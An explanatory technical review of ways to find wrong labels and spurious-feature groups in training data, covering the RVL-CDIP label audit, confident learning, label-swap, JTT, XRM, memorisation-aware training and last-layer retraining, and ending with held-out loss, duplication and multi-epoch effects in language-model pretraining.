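*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, October 2026) describes an audit of every label in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages made public through lawsuits against tobacco companies. The pages are sorted into 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. The original release did not define the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote criteria for each one. Seven undergraduates then checked the pages against the criteria over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or were unsure about.

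About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Of all the pages, 5.2% fitted none of the categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés but 31.3% for letters.

Larson and Leach also ran confident learning on the test split, using eleven kinds of network trained on the training split. Depending on the network, the method estimated that 2.0 to 6.0% of the test labels were wrong. Human reviewers had found 11.8%, including 1.0% they remained unsure about. With its default settings, the method flagged only 10.5 to 22.8% of the wrongly labelled pages, and 40 to 57% of the pages it flagged were wrongly labelled. It found the fewest wrong labels with the most accurate network. Larson and Leach did not apply the method to the training split, which would have required cross-validation, so the audit does not show how well it works there.

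They attribute this to systematic errors. Of the pages that reviewers moved out of "letter" into another category, 84% were memos. If memos of a certain kind are usually labelled "letter", a network will learn to classify them as letters, and its held-out predictions will match the wrong labels.

The best reported accuracy on the benchmark supports this. It is 98.8%, or about 480 errors on the 40,000 test pages. But the reviewers moved 1,166 of those pages to a different category, so the network must have predicted the original, wrong label for at least 686 of them.

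The audit also found that 35.2% of test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training split, often the same form filled in differently. A copy with the same wrong label can hide an error, as it can between folds, but duplicates are probably not the main reason for the poor results. Confident learning found 36% of the wrong labels among product specifications, where 82% of test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate, but only 12% among letters, where 12% of test pages have one.

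Confident learning was still useful for deciding which pages to check first. When the researchers ranked the test pages by how doubtful their labels seemed, 35 to 40% of the 4,719 pages with the most doubtful labels were mislabelled, about three times the rate in the whole test split.

### Signals from a single training run

An approach that needs less computation than cross-validation uses the order in which a network learns its training examples. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) reports experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20 to 80% of the training labels replaced at random. Accuracy on validation images peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. So a network learns much of the general pattern before it memorises most of the wrong labels. This matches the kernel account of training, in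 which gradient descent is slowest to fit different labels on similar photographs.

Developers can record several signals during this period:

- **Early loss.** A wrong label usually has a high loss until the network memorises it.
- **Area under the margin (AUM).** *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes this as the average over training of the margin, the given label's lead over the highest other score.
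- **Forgetting events.** These count how often the network switches between right and wrong on an example. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, explain that frequent switching marks an example as hard to learn and so possibly mislabelled.

Suppose a gull mislabelled "landbird" has margins of −3, −2, −1, 1 and 3 over five epochs, while a correctly labelled gull has margins of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The network fits both labels by the last epoch, but the average margin is −0.4 for the mislabelled gull and 3.8 for the other.

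Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured how quickly this kind of information disappears. They trained an image network, pretrained on ImageNet, for 40 epochs on several sets of labels, some from human annotators and some with artificial errors. They treated the original labels as correct. The table shows the percentage of training labels that differed from the network's prediction.

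| Labels | Wrong labels | Disagreement after epoch 2 | Disagreement after epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, least noisy human set | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, noisiest human set | 39.4 | 39.5 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy human set | 41.3 | 42.0 | 0.0 |

After two epochs, the network's predictions differed from about as many labels as were wrong, but after 40 epochs they differed from almost none. The totals can match even when some of the flagged labels are correct, because false alarms can offset missed errors. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, the network's predictions differed from 8.8% of the labels that Li and colleagues counted as correct. Some of these labels may be wrong, since crowd workers found errors in 5.85% of the CIFAR-100 test labels, but others probably belong to images that are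 hard to classify.

The best time to look also depends on the data and the network. A pretrained network already has useful features, so it can learn the main pattern in two epochs, while one starting from random weights usually takes longer.

### Wrong labels in the gradients of a fitted network

Li and colleagues also found a way to detect wrong labels without held-out predictions or records from earlier in training. Although an example's gradient fades as the network fits its label, the pattern of the gradient across the parameters remains informative. For an example with label $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

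$$\nabla \ell(y) = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla \varphi$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the label and $\varphi$ is its score minus a weighted average of the other scores, with the weights held fixed. Fitting drives $1 - p_y$ towards zero. But this factor is the same for every parameter, so it cancels if one divides the gradient by its own total size:

$$q(y) = \frac{|\nabla \ell(y)|}{\|\nabla \ell(y)\|_1}$$

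The result, which they call the gradient allocation, records which parameters the example would change most, regardless of how large the change would be.

The method averages the allocations of all the examples with the same label. For each example, it finds the other class whose average is most similar to the example's allocation, and recalculates the allocation as if the example had that class's label. If the new allocation is more similar to that class's average than the original was to the average for the given label, the method flags the example. For instance, a cat labelled "dog" activates the network like a cat but produces the error signal of a dog, so its allocation matches neither class well. When the method recalculates the allocation with the label "cat", it matches those of the other cats.

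Li and colleagues compared this label-swap method with confident learning and with TracIn, which adds up the squared size of each example's gradient over copies of the network saved during training. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The first column of results is an average over 11 sets of noisy labels, and the other two cover artificial errors that swap similar classes.

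| Method | Needs | 11 noisy sets | Similar classes, CIFAR-10 | Similar classes, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Saved copies of the network | 0.934 | 0.909 | 0.709 |
| Confident learning | Four more training runs | 0.969 | 0.919 | 0.691 |
| Label-swap | The final network | 0.958 | 0.992 | 0.935 |

The final network's loss averaged about 0.85 on the 11 noisy sets, so each of these methods is a large improvement. Confident learning and label-swap did about equally well on those sets. The number of labels that confident learning flagged was 93% of the true number of errors, compared with 74% for label-swap. But 94% of the labels that label-swap flagged were wrong, compared with 85% for confident learning. Label-swap was also faster, checking 5,000 images in 14 seconds, while confident learning took about 23 minutes.

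These results suggest that cross-validation is no longer clearly the best choice for finding wrong labels, especially when annotators confuse similar classes. The comparison did not include AUM or forgetting events, and all the networks were pretrained. In text classification, label-swap was much weaker, with an average AUC of 0.72 against 0.76 for TracIn.

Some versions of confident learning need less computation, and others are more accurate. *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) reports comparable results from a simple classifier on features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, so cross-validation requires refitting only that classifier. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues argue in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) that a network's ordinary probabilities do not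 properly reflect its uncertainty. They used predictions made with dropout switched on instead, and found label errors more accurately on four image datasets.

### Wrong, rare or hard?

A low held-out probability shows that the other examples do not support a label, but the label may still be right. If the data include only one photograph of a heron at dusk, a network trained without that photograph might give the correct label a probability of 0.1, the same as it gives the wrong label "landbird" on a photograph of a gull. A more accurate network might not help with the heron, because the other photographs may not contain the information needed to classify it.

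George and colleagues relate finding wrong labels to the number of similar examples. If a photograph resembles a hundred others that all have a different label, its own label is probably wrong. If it resembles only two or three, there is too little evidence to tell a wrong label from an exception. If the similar examples are evenly split between two labels, neither label is clearly wrong. A single probability does not distinguish these cases.

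Tracking an example through training only partly helps to show whether its label is wrong. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two images of harmless moles, one wrongly labelled "melanoma" and the other correctly labelled but hard to classify. The network's uncertainty about the two images followed nearly the same curve throughout training. Comparing the network's predictions with the given labels was more informative. The predictions mostly disagreed with wrong labels throughout training, but sometimes agreed with correct labels on hard images. A correctly labelled image unlike any other in the training data could still fail this test, because the network can't learn its label from similar images.

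Spurious features make the problem worse. Ordinary networks misclassified 40% of new images of waterbirds on land. At that rate, held-out predictions would disagree with the correct labels of about 22 of the 56 such images in the Waterbirds training set. A developer who deleted these images as label errors would remove much of the evidence that the background can be misleading.

Deleting suspicious examples automatically can still be worthwhile when many labels are wrong. Li and colleagues removed the examples that label-swap had flagged and retrained the network. Test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 percentage points on average. On clean labels, it changed by at most 0.13 points. But test accuracy is an average over all test examples, so it could rise even if accuracy on a rare group fell. George and colleagues describe a more cautious option, discarding only the suspicious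 labels and training on those examples with methods that can use unlabelled data.

Errors between similar classes are also easy to miss. On CIFAR-100, label-swap found 54% of the human errors that confused unrelated classes, but only 28% of those that confused classes from the same broad group.

Human reviewers can recognise a heron in a photograph even if the training set contains no others. They can also decide that an example fits several classes or none. About half of the errors in RVL-CDIP were pages that fitted no category, so any label the network could predict would have been wrong. By reviewing whole categories, Larson and Leach also found where their own criteria were unclear, and they revised those criteria as they worked.

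Reviewers also make mistakes and disagree, particularly when the classes are hard to tell apart. In the ImageNet audit, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller asked experts to recheck a sample of the images. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for crowd workers, but at first agreed on only 77% of the images.

The experts also checked images that confident learning had not flagged and found label problems in 16% of them, compared with 41% of the flagged images. The method had left 89% of the validation set unflagged, so most of the problems were in images that the crowd workers had never seen. The researchers therefore raised their estimate of the share of wrong labels from 6% to nearly 20%. Developers who want to know how many of their labels are wrong also need to check a random sample of the unflagged examples.

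## Finding and correcting groups on which a network fails

When a network misclassifies correctly labelled examples, its mistakes can reveal a group that it handles badly, such as waterbirds on land. The developer should then give those examples more influence in training rather than delete them. Group DRO does this, but it needs a group label for every training example. Several other methods use the network's own mistakes in place of group labels.

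### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed one of the simplest of these methods, known as JTT:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a small number of epochs, and list the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network on all the data, repeating each listed example many times per epoch.

Training in step 1 has to stop early, because a network that fits every label could leave the list empty. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when that network trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and worse with fewer or more.

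The list contained 87.5% of the training set's waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the list but only 1.2% of the training set. These figures imply a list of about 257 images, with 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and a few landbirds on land. More than half of the list was therefore waterbirds on their usual background. Liu and colleagues think the network got these wrong because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Repeating them still helped, since leaving them off the list lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 percentage points.

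The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

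JTT improved least on MultiNLI, where the list was also least informative. The worst group made up 2.2% of the list, compared with 1.0% of the training set.

Replacing each Waterbirds image on the list with a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The list therefore works as a rough set of group labels, and it doesn't need to identify the particular images that are hard for the network.

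JTT still needs some real group labels, because Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.5%, about 10 points below ordinary training tuned with group labels. They did not need many labels, though. Worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with 119 validation images and 76.0% with half as many. But the developer must know which groups to look for to label even a small set.

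The training set must also contain exceptions that the network gets wrong. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.4% to 61.3% on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its usual background.

### Why ordinary held-out errors are not enough

*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) explains why held-out predictions are not enough by themselves to replace early stopping, even though a network can't memorise labels it never trains on.

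An ordinary network learns something about birds as well as backgrounds, and on Waterbirds it correctly classifies about 60% of new images in its worst group. If a developer divided the training images by whether the network classified them correctly when they were held out of training, a large share of the birds on the "wrong" background would fall among the successes. The background would then be misleading for some images in both parts, so group DRO would have a much smaller difference between the parts to use.

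The ideal network for separating the groups would rely entirely on the background. It would classify every bird on its usual background correctly and misclassify all the others, so its mistakes would separate the groups perfectly. JTT approximates such a network by stopping training at the right moment, while XRM (cross-risk minimisation) deliberately makes its networks worse.

### How XRM works

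1. **Train twins.** Divide the training data at random into two halves and train one network on each. Each twin also predicts the labels of the half it doesn't train on, so every example always has one held-out prediction.
2. **Flip labels.** After each training step, consider replacing each example's current label with its held-out prediction. If the network gives that prediction a probability of $p$ and there are $K$ classes, make the replacement with probability

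$$\left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{K}{K-1}$$

3. **Choose the settings.** Repeat the procedure with different settings, such as learning rates, and keep the twins that end with the most labels changed from the originals. Discard any run in which the twins get every example of some class wrong.
4. **Find the cross-mistakes.** Go back to the original labels and mark every example that at least one twin gets wrong. Do the same for the validation set.
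5. **Train the final network.** Divide each class into marked and unmarked examples, and use these as the groups for group DRO or a similar method.

With two classes, the probability of a flip is $2p - 1$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.8 when $p$ is 0.9, and 0.98 when $p$ is 0.99. The twins therefore change few labels near the start of training, when their held-out predictions are close to random.

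Suppose twin A trains on a photograph of a waterbird in a forest. Twin B has never trained on it and predicts "landbird" with a probability of 0.9, mainly because of the trees. The label will probably change to "landbird", giving twin A one more forest scene with that label to learn from. Twin A then relies more on backgrounds and makes more confident mistakes of the same kind on twin B's images. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber.

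Flipping also stops the twins from memorising the exceptions. Once the label of the forest photograph has changed, twin A no longer trains on the original label, so both twins tend to get the photograph wrong. On Waterbirds, the twins' predictions agreed closely. XRM flipped labels almost only in the two small groups, and the number of flips levelled off during training, so the researchers did not have to find the right moment to stop. Tests without held-out data and without label flipping showed that XRM needed both.

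Counting flips replaces the group-labelled validation set that JTT needs. On Waterbirds, settings that produced more flips led to higher worst-group accuracy in the final network. Training one pair of twins takes about as much computation as one ordinary training run, but the researchers tried ten settings for each dataset, and the final network must be trained separately.

### How well XRM's groups work

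Pezeshki and colleagues report group DRO's worst-group accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. It was 80.4% with XRM's groups, 80.6% with human group labels, and 67.3% without group labels, when group DRO treated each class as a group. So XRM recovered nearly all the benefit of human labels on these datasets.

XRM's lead over other methods was less clear. JTT averaged only 58.9% without group labels for choosing its settings, but a method called bias amplification averaged 79.8%. XRM's groups also worked less well with some other training methods. Training on a subset of CivilComments with equally many examples from each group gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.1% with human labels but 44.6% with XRM's groups.

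XRM can also help a developer discover a spurious feature they had not suspected. On CIFAR-10, which has no group labels, the aeroplanes that the twins classified correctly were typically in blue skies, and the deer were on green backgrounds. The photographs they misclassified were less typical. A developer who compared the two sets could see that the twins relied on background colour.

The groups can be useful even if they don't match the ones a person would choose. On PACS, a collection of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches, XRM's groups partly matched the style of picture for houses, but not at all for dogs. CORAL, which trains a network to use features that behave alike across groups, reached a worst accuracy of 77.3% with XRM's groups and 77.7% with groups chosen by people. With random groups it reached 71.6%, slightly less than ordinary training.

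### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues use the twins' predictions directly, without first dividing the examples into groups. Their method, memorisation-aware training (MAT), adds a fixed term to the new network's scores during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\Big(\text{softmax}\big(f(x_i) + \log \bar p(\cdot \mid x_i)\big),\; y_i\Big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the new network's list of scores, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\bar p(\cdot \mid x_i)$ is a list of calibrated held-out probabilities, one per label. The developer removes the extra term after training, so predictions on new images use only $f$.

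Calibration corrects the twins' probabilities by how often their predictions turn out to be right:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \sum_{\hat y} P(y \mid \hat y)\; p(\hat y \mid x)$$

Here $p(\hat y \mid x)$ is the twins' held-out probability for label $\hat y$. The factor $P(y \mid \hat y)$, taken from their held-out confusion matrix, is the share of examples predicted as $\hat y$ whose given label is $y$.

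For example, suppose the twins look only at the background of Waterbirds images and are always certain. They predict "landbird" for all 3,554 images with a land background, but 56 of these show waterbirds. The calibrated probability of "waterbird" is therefore 56/3,554, or 1.6%, on land and 1,057/1,241, or 85.2%, on water.

Suppose also that the new network starts with equal scores for both labels. With the extra term, its probability for each label then equals the calibrated probability. The slope of the loss with respect to the given label's score has magnitude one minus that label's probability. Multiplying this by the number of images in a group shows how strongly that group influences the network at the start of training.

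| Group | Images | Probability of given label | Loss per image | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 98.4% | 0.02 | 55 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.6% | 4.15 | 55 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 14.8% | 1.91 | 157 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 85.2% | 0.16 | 157 |

On land backgrounds, the combined effect of the 56 waterbird images on the network's output is equal and opposite to that of the 3,498 landbird images. The effects also cancel on water backgrounds. The extra term already contains everything the background can predict about the label, so the network can reduce its loss only by using the birds or memorising individual images. In ordinary training, images in all four groups would start with a 50% probability for each label, and the landbirds on land would have about 62 times the combined effect of the waterbirds on land.

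The next table compares worst-group test accuracy, in per cent. "Validation labels" means the researchers used human group labels only to choose the settings and the stopping time.

| Method | Human group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
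| MAT | None | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |
| MAT | Validation labels | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation labels | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

Without human group labels, MAT did about as well as XRM with group DRO on three of the datasets. On CivilComments it trailed by 4.1 points and was less than one point better than ordinary training. With validation labels, the same training method reached 74.0% there, so the problem was probably in using XRM's groups to choose the settings.

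Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting the scores has a more lasting effect than reweighting examples. In a small experiment with logistic regression, reweighting changed the path of training but not the final classifier, while a shift changed both. However, that shift grew with the model's weights, whereas the shift in MAT's loss is fixed. Under cross-entropy, a fixed shift becomes equivalent to reweighting by a fixed amount once the margins are large. For a waterbird on land in the example, that weight would be about 62. MAT's effect could therefore fade during long training, as the effect of ordinary reweighting does. In practice, the researchers ended training when worst-group validation accuracy stopped improving.

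### Retraining only the last layer

Correcting a network may not require training a new one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tested it on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the original backgrounds. A network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds scored 94% on grey and 38.4% on the original backgrounds. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but gave the background too much weight in their final decision.

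Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps all the layers except the last, then trains a new last layer on held-out examples, with equal numbers from each group. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. These results were close to group DRO's overall, although DFR needed group labels only for the validation set.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out examples worked much better than the original training examples for this step. This is unsurprising, because the earlier layers were already trained on the original examples' labels, as they were in Feldman and Zhang's failed shortcut.

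Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, removed the need for group labels during retraining. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains a network on 80% of the data until it fits nearly every label. It then retrains the last layer on the other 20%, giving each example a weight proportional to

$$\beta_y\, e^{-\gamma \hat p}$$

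Here $\hat p$ is the original network's probability for the given label, $\beta_y$ compensates for unequal class sizes, and the developer chooses $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with a probability of 0.05 gets about 63 times the weight of one in the same class with a probability of 0.99. At this setting, each of the four Waterbirds groups had between 15% and 31% of the total weight. The developer doesn't need to stop the original network early, because the weights come from examples it never trained on.

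AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds, compared with JTT's 86.7%. On average, AFR required 6% more computation than ordinary training, while JTT required 205% more. AFR also did better on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, for which *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) gives worst-group accuracies of 72.4% for AFR and 60.4% for JTT.

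On CelebA, however, AFR reached only 82.0%. The network does worst on blond men and second worst on blond women, and there are about 14 times as many blond women as blond men. If $\gamma$ is large enough to give blond men much influence, blond women get far too much. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate network to find the best possible weights from the original predictions and class labels, and it couldn't balance the groups either. This suggests a limit for any method that weights examples using only this information, including JTT.

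### Does held-out data help by itself?

Some earlier experiments had suggested that retraining the last layer on held-out data could help even when that data had the same skew as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying how balanced each set was while keeping the amount of data fixed. It compared retraining with ordinary training on all the data, including the held-out part.

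Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. It was no better than ordinary training when both sets were equally skewed, and it did harm when the held-out set was more skewed. Hill and colleagues conclude that AFR succeeds because its weights make the held-out set effectively more balanced. So held-out examples help mainly by showing which examples need more weight, and retraining on them without reweighting them does little.

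The groups in the held-out set don't have to be exactly equal in size. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) replaced the original held-out sets used by DFR, AFR and two similar methods with sets of the same total size but unequal groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA stayed about the same or improved. This is useful when examples from a rare group are expensive to collect.

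Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) are more sceptical of DFR. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, they examined it on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy even though the network remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Published comparisons can also understate how much these methods depend on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes some methods that need no group labels for training, but it uses group labels to select the final version of every network. A developer without group labels would probably get worse results. A few may be enough, though. On Waterbirds, AFR achieved almost its full improvement with about five group-labelled validation images.

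### Exceptions and wrong labels look alike

All these methods can mistake wrong labels for exceptions. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that the CrossSplit method also trains two networks on separate halves of the data, but treats their confident mistakes as signs of wrong labels.

Suppose 5% of the Waterbirds images, about 240, had wrong labels. If JTT's early network predicted different labels for most of these images, its list of misclassified images would nearly double in length, and the new network would train on each wrong label many times. A method that upweights mistakes could then do worse than ordinary training.

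Some methods try to solve both problems, one after the other. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes one, KNN-RAD, that first corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours in the network's features, and then retrains the last layer. But if the features depend heavily on the background, the nearest neighbours of a waterbird in a forest may be landbirds, and the method could replace the waterbird's correct label with a wrong one.

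### When the simple feature is the right one

XRM assumes that the feature a network learns fastest is the spurious one. This is reasonable for Waterbirds, where the background is easy to learn and irrelevant to the species. But in a classifier for ripe tomatoes, colour is both the easiest feature to learn and good evidence of ripeness. XRM would group together the tomatoes whose colour is misleading, and group DRO would then train the final network to rely less on colour.

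Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate the problem with four versions of ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits with two classes. A network can classify the digits by colour, which is easy to learn, or by shape, which is harder. In the test set of each version, one feature is as reliable as in training, and the other agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label in training, followed by the test accuracy of ordinary training, XRM with group DRO, and an ideal classifier that uses only the reliable feature.

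| Shape, training | Colour, training | Reliable feature | Ordinary | XRM | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% | 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| 85% | 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| 85% | 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM helped in both versions where shape was the reliable feature, but did serious harm in both versions where colour was. When colour was reliable and agreed with 75% of the training labels, XRM lowered test accuracy from 75% to 40%.

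No improvement to XRM could solve this using the same data. In two of the versions, shape agrees with 75% of the training labels and colour with 85%. After the researchers pool the training images, these two versions have the same statistical distribution, so a training method that receives only these images and labels must treat both alike. A classifier that uses only shape will score 75% when shape is reliable and 10% when colour is, while one that uses only colour will score 10% when shape is reliable and 85% when colour is. Neither classifier does well in both versions.

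More held-out data of the same kind would not help, because it would have the same distribution. XRM's own validation groups would not reveal the problem either. They come from the same twins, so a network would score better on them by ignoring colour, even when colour was the right feature to use. The good averages on Waterbirds and the other three benchmarks don't address this objection, because researchers chose those datasets knowing that the easy feature was misleading.

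The missing information has to come from outside the pooled data. A person can supply it by looking at the marked examples and deciding whether the feature should count. Data from several sources can also supply it. The researchers built the version with reliable shape and 85% colour agreement by combining two sets of images. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one set and 90% in the other, while shape agreed 75% of the time in both. If a developer still knows which set each image came from, the difference in colour's agreement is evidence against relying on colour.

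*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) introduces GIC, a method that compares the training set with another dataset that has a different mix of groups. GIC trains a classifier to find a feature that predicts the label well in the training set, but whose relation to the label changes between the two datasets. A reliable feature would have the same relation to the label in both. The comparison dataset doesn't need labels, but if it has the same mix of groups as the training set, it provides no evidence about which feature is spurious.

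Group DRO can fail even when the source of each image is known. Pezeshki and colleagues also ran it with the original two sets of ColorMNIST images as its groups, and its worst-group accuracy was only 10.1%, compared with 69.7% using XRM's groups. Colour was a better guide than shape in both sets, so a network could do well on each by relying on colour.

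## Where large language models fit their training data and where they do not

The image classifiers in the earlier experiments trained on the same photographs many times. A large language model spends most of its training in pretraining, where it learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, usually in only one or a few passes over an enormous corpus. It is very unlikely to reach zero training error at this stage. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example answers, often in several passes, and zero training error is common there. They may also train a separate reward model on human judgements of which answers are better.

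### Why the loss in one pass is a held-out loss

At each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a new batch of text, and the developer records the loss before the update. If the model has never trained on that text, the recorded loss is a held-out loss. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, states the condition precisely. Let $w_t$ be the parameters before step $t$. Then

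$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss on batch } t \mid w_t\big] = \text{loss of } w_t \text{ on new text}$$

as long as the batch is a random sample from the source of the text and is independent of $w_t$. In a second pass the equation fails, because $w_t$ already depends on the batch.

The losses recorded during a single pass therefore work much like out-of-fold predictions, and they cover every document without extra training runs. They aren't quite as good, because a weaker model scored the early documents, so a developer should compare a document only with others from about the same point in training. Recomputing all the losses with the finished model would make them comparable, but they would then be training losses.

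Image classification lacks this advantage. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) notes that its CIFAR networks began revisiting images after 0.5% of training. Small-batch training had the highest training loss of the methods compared and the lowest test loss.

Single-pass training was once unusual for language models too. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) reported that developers then trained such models for tens to hundreds of epochs, and proposed training for only one. It found that one epoch on a larger dataset was 1.9 to 3.3 times as fast as ten epochs on a smaller one, with no overfitting.

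### Duplicated text

A single pass over a corpus can still show the model the same text many times. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists web templates, announcements, quotations and copied code among common duplicates. Developers usually remove whole documents that closely match others, which misses passages repeated inside otherwise different documents. Comparing wording also misses documents that make the same points in different words. After removing textual duplicates, *CuraWeb* (2026) found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, with duplication rates as high as 99.96%.

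Suppose 10% of the tokens come from text the model has already trained on. If their average loss is 1.0 and the average loss on new text is 3.0, the recorded loss is 2.8, which understates the loss on new text. A validation set drawn at random from the same corpus has a similar problem, since it contains near-copies of training documents, as the RVL-CDIP test set did.

Duplicates can also make the model worse. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters with 10% of the training tokens taken from a small pool of repeated documents. They kept that share fixed and varied the size of the pool, so the documents in a smaller pool were repeated more often. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, which for the largest model was about 155 repeats of a pool of about 4.5 million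 tokens.

At the worst settings, held-out loss rose by 1.0 to 4.2%. Loss falls slowly with extra computation, so even a small increase cancels the benefit of a lot of computation. The largest model did no better than one trained without repeats with 67% as much computation. The 67% figure depends on a curve fitted to six training runs, so it is less certain than the existence of a peak.

What counts as a duplicate also seems to depend on the model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the gradients that a document and its translation produce. The two gradients were more alike in more capable models, so training on a translation was more like training on the original again. They also found that in a deduplicated corpus, beyond about ten million documents, very similar documents became much more common than the trend in smaller samples predicted.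 Limiting the supply of unique documents hardly harmed small models but did harm larger ones, so a developer who tests a corpus on small models could miss the problem.

### Several epochs

High-quality text is scarce enough that developers increasingly repeat it on purpose, which makes training loss misleading. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that models trained on fewer unique tokens for more epochs had better training loss because they overfitted, so the paper relied on held-out loss instead.

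In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models for many epochs on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Validation loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained models reduced the rise. Part of the rise therefore comes from errors that differ from one model to the next, much as image networks that memorise the same labels disagree about new images.

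How many epochs are useful depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much fresh text would have lowered the loss as much as the repeats did. If a model trains for $R$ epochs on $U$ unique tokens and ends with the loss that a single pass over $U_{\text{eq}}$ tokens would give, each repeated token is worth

$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{RU - U}$$

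fresh ones. With two epochs, $\eta$ was between 0.87 and 1.02, so the second pass was nearly as good as new data. It fell to one half after four or five epochs when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten epochs with 300 tokens per parameter.

They also compared repeated data with the same amount of fresh data. For a model with $N$ parameters, repetition raised the held-out loss, in bits per byte of text, by about

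$$0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = (R-1)\frac{N}{U}$$

For a model with 300 million parameters trained for five epochs, the increase is about 0.043 with 600 million unique tokens but 0.008 with 3 billion. Repeating the same corpus harms larger models more. In separate runs on one billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

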